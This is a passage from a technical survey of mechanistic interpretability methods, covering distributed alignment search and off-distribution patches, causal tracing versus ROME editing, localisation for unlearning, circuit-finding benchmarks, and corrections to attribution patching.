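Wu and colleagues also question how often DAS would mislead anyone. They consider an accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component need not change the answer by itself, since four heads send the position message and three do most of the reading. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree about where the message is, and a researcher who required high accuracy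 would not have placed it in the MLP.

Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned directions that made the model answer one factual prompt with the answer to another, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower, although patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. But Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force one particular answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about DAS trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

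*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a possible precaution, a search that ignores patching effects and looks for groups of directions that carry little information about one another. This search would exclude the diagonal in the toy example, because the amount of (1, 1) in an ordinary activation always equals the amount of (1, −1).

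*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares each learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same site. The MLP direction fails this test, because patching it had an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole state had an effect of −8%. A learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without being spurious, since the good direction in the residual stream also did (140.7% against 123.6%). A direction is much more suspicious if it works where patching the whole state does nothing.

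### Harmless and pernicious states

The activation (3, 2) is off-distribution, meaning no ordinary input produces it. Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how common such states are. They tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two classes of activation, rebuilding activations from a small set of learned features, and DAS. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

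Copying individual neurons has the same problem. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this. Replacing every number in the component also avoids it, because the component really produced the new activation.

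An unusual state can be harmless, for example if the change lies entirely in an inert direction. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a dormant pathway or primes the network to behave differently in another context. They illustrate the first kind with a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. One of its units computes

max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄).

The class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. The network's output is now "A" solely because of this unit, which no natural activation switches on. The same patch also changes the output for the other B activation to "A", but through a unit that real A activations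 use, and this difference in mechanism can't be detected from the network's outputs alone.

In the second kind, a patch seems harmless in the contexts the experimenter tested but changes the answer in another. This kind is harder to rule out because nobody can test every context.

Grant and colleagues tried to keep patched activations close to natural ones by adding a penalty to DAS. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the distance between them without lowering accuracy. They caution that a patch close to natural activations may still use dormant pathways, and they had no general method for telling harmful states from harmless ones.

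### Planting the pathways

Researchers cannot easily evaluate such a method in an ordinary network because they do not know which patches worked for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen avoided this problem by planting dormant pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

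Each planted unit outputs

max(0, amount of direction u in the layer's input − b),

where b is slightly more than the largest amount of u on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the models answer as before. If a patch pushes the input past b, the unit can influence the answer. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 set-ups, and compared the answers with the planted pathways on and off. When a successful patch stopped working with the pathways off, they knew that it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

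In three versions of the experiment, the pathways used new units, one existing neuron, or 64 existing neurons, and their activity could go outside its normal range. In a fourth version, the pathways spread the signal over 128 existing neurons and kept each neuron within its normal range, so only the combination of activity levels was unusual.

The first detectors of wrong-mechanism successes measured how far the patched activation was from natural ones. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two common distance measures, one based on the nearest natural activations and one on the local shape of the natural data, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no higher than 0.62 on the other.

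Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation was enough to trigger a planted pathway, whereas a genuine change of answer often needed a larger one. Similarly, in the toy example, the diagonal patch moves the activation by 2.8 and changes the output, while replacing both numbers moves it by 4 and leaves the output unchanged.

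Liu and Chen's own detector repeats the patched run while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. On the first three versions, it scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These results are partly built into the test, because holding a new unit at its natural value of zero effectively switches off the planted pathway, and Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check.

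The fourth version is the real test, and the detector scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on it in the three larger models. Checking combinations of neurons against similar natural runs raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task. It did not work on pronouns in Qwen (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57).

DAS readily found the planted pathways when Liu and Chen trained it on the altered models. In the three versions without the range limit, a planted pathway supplied more than half of the effect in 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2 with new units, for example, DAS changed the pronoun in 91% of cases, and a planted pathway supplied most of the effect in 90% of those. Requiring high accuracy on new examples would not have ruled out these results, although it would have ruled out the MLP direction on the names task.

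With the range limit, the share was only 6–25%. When GPT-2 had to choose between "is" and "are", the share was at most about 7% in all four versions, probably because the model's own signal for grammatical number was easier to use. DAS finds whichever route is easier, so its success depends on what alternatives the network contains.

Penalising unusual downstream activity helped in GPT-2. On the pronoun task without the range limit, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded in 87–89% of cases. The penalty did not fix the problem when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the model's genuine signal, as at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied mainly on planted pathways.

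### Unmodified models

The planted pathways show what DAS can do when an easy shortcut exists, but not how often training creates one. To investigate this, Liu and Chen applied the downstream test to the original models and counted successes in which out-of-range activity contributed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, such cases made up at most 0.8% of any standard method's successes, including those of ordinary DAS. Patching the whole residual stream at one token position produced no such cases in any model.

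The exception was a restricted form of DAS, tested in Qwen2.5-7B, that could use neither the direction ordinary DAS had found nor the one to four directions in which activations varied most. When the choice was between "is" and "are", about 30% of its successes relied on out-of-range activity, both with one high-variance direction excluded (49 of 154) and with four (47 of 155). All of these cases came from patches at the last token, where only 2 of ordinary DAS's 808 successes relied on such activity. The neurons involved were normally active, so the patch had pushed them beyond their usual range rather than activated silent ones. Without planted pathways, nobody can confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism.

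In Pythia-6.9B with one direction excluded, however, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of those successes relied on out-of-range activity. The most likely explanation is that the real signal extends over more directions than the search excluded, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that networks spread information widely.

Dormant pathways may be more common than the low rates suggest. In the altered models, the same criterion detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes without the range limit, but at most 2.6% with it. The criterion was also applied only to MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway through attention heads.

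### Whole components and learned directions

Patching a whole component is much less prone to this error. The inserted activation is one the component produced on a real input, so the patch cannot turn variation in a part that has no effect on the output into activity in a part that is normally inactive. The activation may still be inconsistent with the rest of the network, as borrowed values can be in ablation, and might activate a dormant pathway in a later layer.

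If one component carries both the subject's number and its gender, patching the whole component changes both, and the experimenter cannot tell which one mattered. Patching along a learned direction can separate them, but the freedom to choose a direction makes success weaker evidence. In the extreme case, according to work by Sutter and colleagues that Liu and Chen cite, a flexible enough search can match any network to any algorithm.

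A high score on new examples is therefore not enough to show that the network normally uses a learned direction in an MLP. The experimenter can also patch the whole MLP, remove the direction's inert part, and check whether any component writes to the direction on ordinary inputs. If the whole-MLP patch does nothing and no component normally writes to the direction, someone could still use it to control the network from that layer, but the layer may have no part in the behaviour.

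## Whether the located layer is the best layer to edit

Researchers who edit facts in language models have also had to distinguish where a behaviour can be changed from where it arises. In 2022, one group traced facts to a few layers, edited the facts in those layers, and took the success of the edits as evidence that they had located the facts correctly. A year later, other researchers showed that edits in other layers work about as well.

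### Tracing the Space Needle

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the method whose noise Li and Janson later replaced with a trained constant. It is a form of denoising. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens that name the subject, so the model loses track of what the sentence is about. The experimenter then repeats this run with a single clean state restored, the residual stream at one token after one layer, and calculates the

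tracing effect = P(Seattle, state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces a similar sentence, for which the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.461, half of the drop.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a state helped most at the last token of the sentence in the final layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. The effect at the subject's last token peaked at 8.7 percentage points in layer 15.

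Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking around layer 17, while restoring attention layers recovered only 1.6. They also tried restoring a state while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they had acted through the MLP layers above them. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

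### Moving it to Paris

To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. ROME treats the matrix W as a memory. Multiplying W by a key, a vector that identifies the subject, gives a value, a vector that encodes the model's information about that subject.

Suppose the aim is to make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME first averages the layer's internal activity at the end of "Space Needle" over several short texts, which gives the key k. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. Finally, it changes the matrix so that k retrieves v:

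new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the formula changes the values those keys retrieve as little as possible. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k is (1, 0), the edit changes the value for the key (1, 0) and leaves the value for (0, 1) unchanged.

After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer to the true one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edits. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over to rephrased prompts best when made at the last token of the subject's name and at layer 18, right next to the layer where tracing peaked. They took this as evidence that they understood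 both where and how the model stores facts.

### One fact at a time

The two peaks matched on average over many facts. But if tracing shows where a model stores a particular fact, it should also predict where an edit to that fact will work. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Edits to this model usually changed layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

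Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored the edits by how much they raised the probability P of the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before).

A larger tracing effect went with a slightly lower editing score in layer 6, the usual choice for ROME (correlation −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

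These percentages make tracing look worse than they should. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there were few failures to predict, and the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But they also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most clearly on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject.

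### Why tracing and editing disagree

Tracing may assign some facts to the wrong layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Both prompts begin with the same three words, and in a model that processes text from left to right, the states at those words can't depend on what follows, so whatever the model recalled at the subject's name was the same both times. The shift must have come from the later words or from chance differences in the noise, and neither is evidence of where the model stores the fact.

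Errors in tracing are probably not the whole explanation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words, LLaDA and Dream. In both, causal tracing agreed closely with two other localisation methods, one of which removed MLP layers. Across layers, the tracing results correlated strongly with edit success in LLaDA (0.98) but much less in Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a wider range of layers. The three methods could share an error, but edits working across many layers would weaken the correlation even if tracing were right.

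Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing restores activations, so it finds where information about a fact is present while the model runs, which may be well after the layer whose weights supplied it. A successful edit shows where changing the weights can alter the answer.

An edit can also override a fact without touching the weights that store it. Suppose a layer in the middle of the network adds 3 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris", and an edit makes an earlier layer subtract 5. The total is −2, so the model answers "Paris", even though the middle layer still adds 3. Similarly, in medicine, relieving a symptom by treating one site does not prove that the disease began there. Losing the left visual cortex stopped Sprague's cats from turning to the right, but they did so again after he removed the right colliculus.

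Hase and colleagues summarise the override hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit to one of them is poor evidence that the fact was already stored there. But swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

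Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an even clearer case of edits working in arbitrary places. Earlier researchers had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. When Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random heads, the chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

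But the vectors came from the same activity used to choose the heads, so heads with a weak signal also got poor vectors. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. They then trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, so an edit's success does not show that the behaviour is located solely in the edited head. The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be related to what the model knows.

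### Changing the answer or removing the fact

An edit that overrides a fact may be enough for someone who only wants a different answer. It is less useful for removing private or dangerous information, because the old fact may come back. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, therefore tested whether the choice of location affects how thoroughly an edit replaces the original fact.

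They edited facts about which sport an athlete plays in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the layers that look up the sport, they trained simple classifiers to read it from the model's activations and chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They expected causal tracing to favour components that turn knowledge already present into an answer. Editing those components could leave the knowledge intact for other kinds of question.

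Guo, Syed and colleagues edited models to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. They then retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in layers chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. Classifiers could also still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing. This result is weaker evidence, since classifiers had also been used to choose the lookup layers.

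The advantage did not hold when Guo, Syed and colleagues changed every athlete in one sport to golf, where most choices of location worked about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the small groups of athletes, because in the other tasks the facts came back too easily or not at all. Guo, Syed and colleagues present their results as a reply to Hase and colleagues, but both groups agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Editing the locations it identified often worked no better than updating the whole model. Guo, Syed and colleagues give evidence that another way of locating facts does help, at least when the aim is to remove the original fact.

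### Facts stored in known weights

When an edit to an ordinary model fails, it could mean that location doesn't matter or that the researchers chose the wrong location. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty by choosing in advance where the models would store the facts to be forgotten. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on questions about invented authors. To teach the models the facts they would later have to forget, the researchers updated a random 10% of the vectors that the MLP layers add to the residual stream and kept all other weights fixed.

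Lee and colleagues then tried to remove these facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Under four unlearning methods, changing the right vectors rather than the wrong ones made no significant difference to the balance between forgetting these facts and keeping the rest (all p-values were above 0.3). They also trained each MLP layer directly to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, and training the wrong vectors worked about as well as training the right ones. Their scores did not measure whether further training would bring the facts back.

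*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning methods mainly change the weights that hold the facts to be forgotten. The researchers trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three kept. The score is the probability that a random weight from those assigned to the forgotten groups shows more sign of the method's changes than a random weight from outside them, so 0.5 is chance.

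For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515 and a method given the location of the right weights scored 0.915, yet the existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well. When Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on other personal details and prompted them for the forgotten addresses, the method given the location leaked the fewest. For details made up of numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to leaking.

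The two studies are compatible if location matters less for suppressing an answer than for keeping it suppressed. Differences in their design could also explain the results. In LACUNA, the personal details to be kept were in different weights from those to be forgotten, which makes it easier to remove one set without harming the other. Lee and colleagues had trained all the weights on the facts to be kept, including the weights that later learned the facts to be forgotten. They also compared the right and wrong locations using the same unlearning method, whereas the informed method in LACUNA had a different training objective from the methods it was compared with. LACUNA therefore gives less direct evidence that location alone made the difference.

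### Choosing where to edit now

Causal tracing can still help to narrow the choice. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) used it to choose which layers to edit so that a vision-language model would forget particular people. Editing the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects removed much of the model's knowledge of those people and preserved most of the rest. Editing middle-ranked layers removed too little, and editing random or low-ranked layers worked only by damaging what the model should have kept. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but editing them removed almost nothing. Tracing was therefore a good guide for choosing among MLP layers, but not for choosing between MLP and attention layers.

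Locating components before training may be less useful for skills than for facts, because training can change which components a skill depends on. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. The circuits changed even on tasks the models already did well, and the attention components changed much more than the MLP components. Training only the components located beforehand may therefore freeze others that the model would have come to use. Chen and colleagues suggest that this approach has seemed successful largely because researchers tried it on factual knowledge, which depends mostly on the more stable MLP layers.

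Some editing methods still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) chooses the seven consecutive MLP layers with the largest total tracing effect, layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* instead tries edits at different tokens and groups of layers and measures which work best. This is a more direct way to find a good place to edit, and it doesn't require knowing where the model stores the fact.

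## How often localisation methods find the right component

Boglioni and colleagues decided in advance which weights would store each fact, so they could tell whether an unlearning method had changed the right ones. Researchers test localisation methods in a similar way, by building networks whose mechanism they already know. In an ordinary network they don't know the right answer, but they can repeat the measurement with new prompts or a slightly different procedure. If the result keeps changing, it is poor evidence about where a behaviour is, though a stable result may still be wrong.

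### Programs compiled into transformers

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it exactly, without training, so the network's mechanism is known from the start. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues used two compiled networks to test three automatic methods for finding circuits, and the methods did not fully recover the known circuits.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) traced the failure to how the known circuit was defined. One of the programs outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head reads the input directly but uses only the tokens' positions, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation of that connection deletes the positions and breaks the program, while resample ablation replaces them with identical ones and changes nothing. Conmy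 and colleagues had counted every connection needed under zero ablation as part of the circuit, but their search methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit by resample ablation too, and made all three methods test single connections, every method recovered both circuits perfectly.

Even complete knowledge of a network therefore doesn't settle which components are responsible for a task. Someone still has to decide whether supplying a constant, such as the positions, counts as part of the task.

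The perfect scores are also less impressive than they seem, because compiled networks are unusually easy to separate into parts. Most of their weights and activations are zero. Tracr also stores each of the program's variables in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changing one component therefore rarely alters the effect of another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of 129 compiled programs, the interaction effect was essentially zero (below 0.00001) for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

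Noising and denoising therefore agree on most of these programs, but they gave very different results for the name mover head L9H9 in GPT-2 small. A method that would miss L9H9 because other heads compensate for its loss could still get a perfect score on most of the compiled programs.

### Networks trained to imitate a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic in *InterpBench*. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 to imitate compiled programs and one to imitate a simplified version of the names circuit. For each network, they chose which heads and MLP layers should carry out each part of the program. During training, they replaced a part's value with the value it takes on another input, in both the program and the network, and rewarded the network for responding as the program did.

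An earlier version of this training did not test the remaining components, so they could carry out part of the computation. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped those components' values and penalised any change in the output. They trained each of the 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

These networks provide a rare direct check on zero ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their averages, only those in the intended circuit affected the output, whereas with zeros, components outside it affected the output too. They acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely right. But the training allows an outside component to contribute a constant, which zeroing would remove, as in the toy network.

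Gupta and colleagues then compared five search methods on the 16 networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them directly and discards those that make little difference, performed best. A method using gradients averaged over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from it. Ordinary attribution patching, a faster gradient method, did poorly, perhaps partly because the training had left these networks with very small gradients.

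Each of these networks performs only one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these networks will not give accurate circuits in large models. That is reasonable, but success on these networks is much weaker evidence that a method will work in large models.

### One known circuit and several unknown ones

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), on which Mueller and colleagues compared optimal constants with means, has one network with a known circuit, for the names task. A method's score on this network is the probability that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5.

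In ordinary models, where the true circuit is unknown, they measure how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour. If m is the logit difference, then

faithfulness = (m with the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit gives the right answer the same advantage over the wrong one as the full model does. The benchmark's error score averages the distance from 1 over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. The table compares the two kinds of test on the names task.

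| Method for ranking connections | Known circuit (higher is better) | Error in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Error in Qwen2.5-0.5B (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, matched prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, means | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
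| Gradients averaged between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gradients averaged between two activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Even the best method ranked a connection from outside the circuit above a real one about 19% of the time. Exact patching did worst, although most of the other methods are designed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. A small sample would normally push the score towards 0.5, which is chance level, so it probably doesn't explain exact patching's score of 0.28 by itself. But the test used only one known circuit, so the result could be a quirk of that network.

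A method can also be good at finding a known circuit but poor at preserving the model's behaviour. Attribution patching with mean activations had the second-highest score for finding the known circuit, but a large error in preserving behaviour in GPT-2 small. Part of that difference comes from the test's bias towards matched prompts.

Newer methods have lowered the error on some tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team noticed that a connection could help on some samples of prompts and hurt on others, so it drew repeated samples and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. With this and two other changes to how it selected connections, the team got an error of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen on the names task. On multiple-choice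 questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, its error was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching.

Arad and colleagues list no score on the known circuit for any of the new methods. The competition therefore shows progress in finding small circuits that behave like the model, but not in finding the right connections.

### The same circuit under different tests

The names circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in their original test. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got results above 100% and below 0%. Replacing values with averages gave higher scores than replacing them with values from other prompts. Ablating single connections instead of whole components raised the score, and ignoring which token positions belonged to the circuit lowered it. Ablating single connections at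 specific positions, which closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues had proposed, gave a median well over 100%.

Some of the variation comes from how the results are averaged, not from ablation. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences before comparing them gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower figure on their data.

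Scores for individual prompts were also often far from the average, so a circuit that matches the model on average could still differ from it on many sentences. A few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, but such extreme percentages can arise when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so they don't necessarily mean that the circuit behaves erratically.

A search for circuits can give different results on different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets. They also reworded prompts, changed the corrupted inputs and varied the search settings. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the names task, grammatical agreement and the task about years. They compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number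 in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, would score 50/150, or one third.

Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in the data or settings could produce very different circuits. The effect of patching a connection differed greatly from prompt to prompt, even when it was computed exactly. Approximating the effect adds noise, and choosing a cut-off then turns small differences in scores into different lists of connections.

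A component may matter more in some sentences than in others, so large variation between prompts is not in itself an error. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads in the names circuit, the denoising effect varied between prompts by more than its average size. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, enough to estimate most of the averages well. If the standard deviation equals the average effect, the standard error is about 3% of that effect with 1,000 pairs and 14% with 50. An error of 14% could easily reverse the ranking of two heads with similar effects.

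Using more prompts would not remove the disagreement between methods. Several different circuits may also preserve a behaviour equally well, and if so, showing that one of them preserves it is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

### A shortcut for billions of components

Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every component, which is impractical in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that finds how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. If a component's activation is a in one run and a′ in the other, the estimate is

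estimated effect = gradient at a · (a′ − a).

Attribution patching treats the network's response as a straight line. Suppose the output is a² and the patch changes a from 1 to 3. The gradient at 1 is 2 and a increases by 2, so the estimated effect is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8.

The error can be far worse in attention. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token barely responds to a tiny change, although a large change could redirect it completely. For two tokens, the weight on one might be 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the difference between their scores. If a patch lowers x from 10 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but attribution patching predicts a drop of about 0.0005 and would miss the component. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B. They fixed most of them by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only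 for the computation that follows.

Attribution patching can also miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. If the method overestimates the subtraction by a tenth, it estimates the effect as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass, removing a different layer's contribution each time, so that the two effects don't always cancel.

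After ranking components by their estimated effect, researchers can patch the highest-ranked ones exactly to remove false positives. This doesn't recover components that the estimate ranked too low to check. Patching random groups of the remaining components puts a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be.

### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which earlier corrections relied on, had almost no correlation with the curvature of the network's response (0.04). Using it to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%. They instead add the next term in the standard series approximation:

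corrected effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ = a′ − a and H describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the example with a², δ is 2 and H is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4 and gives the true effect of 8. In a real network the correction is not exact, so Zhang and Wang also divide a large change into smaller steps and correct each one.

They took the results of exact patching as the true effects. They then measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects.

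| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

A single correction made the estimate worse in Pythia-410M because the change in activation was too large for the formula, so the correction overshot. The corrections helped only a little on factual prompts. Dividing the change into more steps should eventually give the exact effect, so it is odd that the error hardly changed in Gemma-2-9B. The network's response may change very abruptly between the two activations, or the estimate and the exact patch may not measure quite the same change.

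These errors affect which heads an experimenter would pick. Uncorrected attribution patching missed some of the five heads with the largest effects under exact patching. For names, it found 87.6% of them on average in GPT-2 small and 77.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual prompts, it found 46.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and 31.3% in Pythia-410M.

Attribution patching underestimated the effect of some heads in GPT-2 small, including L4H11, which helps to detect the repeated name. Under exact patching, L4H11 had an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so an experimenter who kept the top 15 heads would now include it.

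The size of the correction also helps identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide the correction by the original estimate, which for L4H11 gives 0.23 / 0.174, or about 1.3. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

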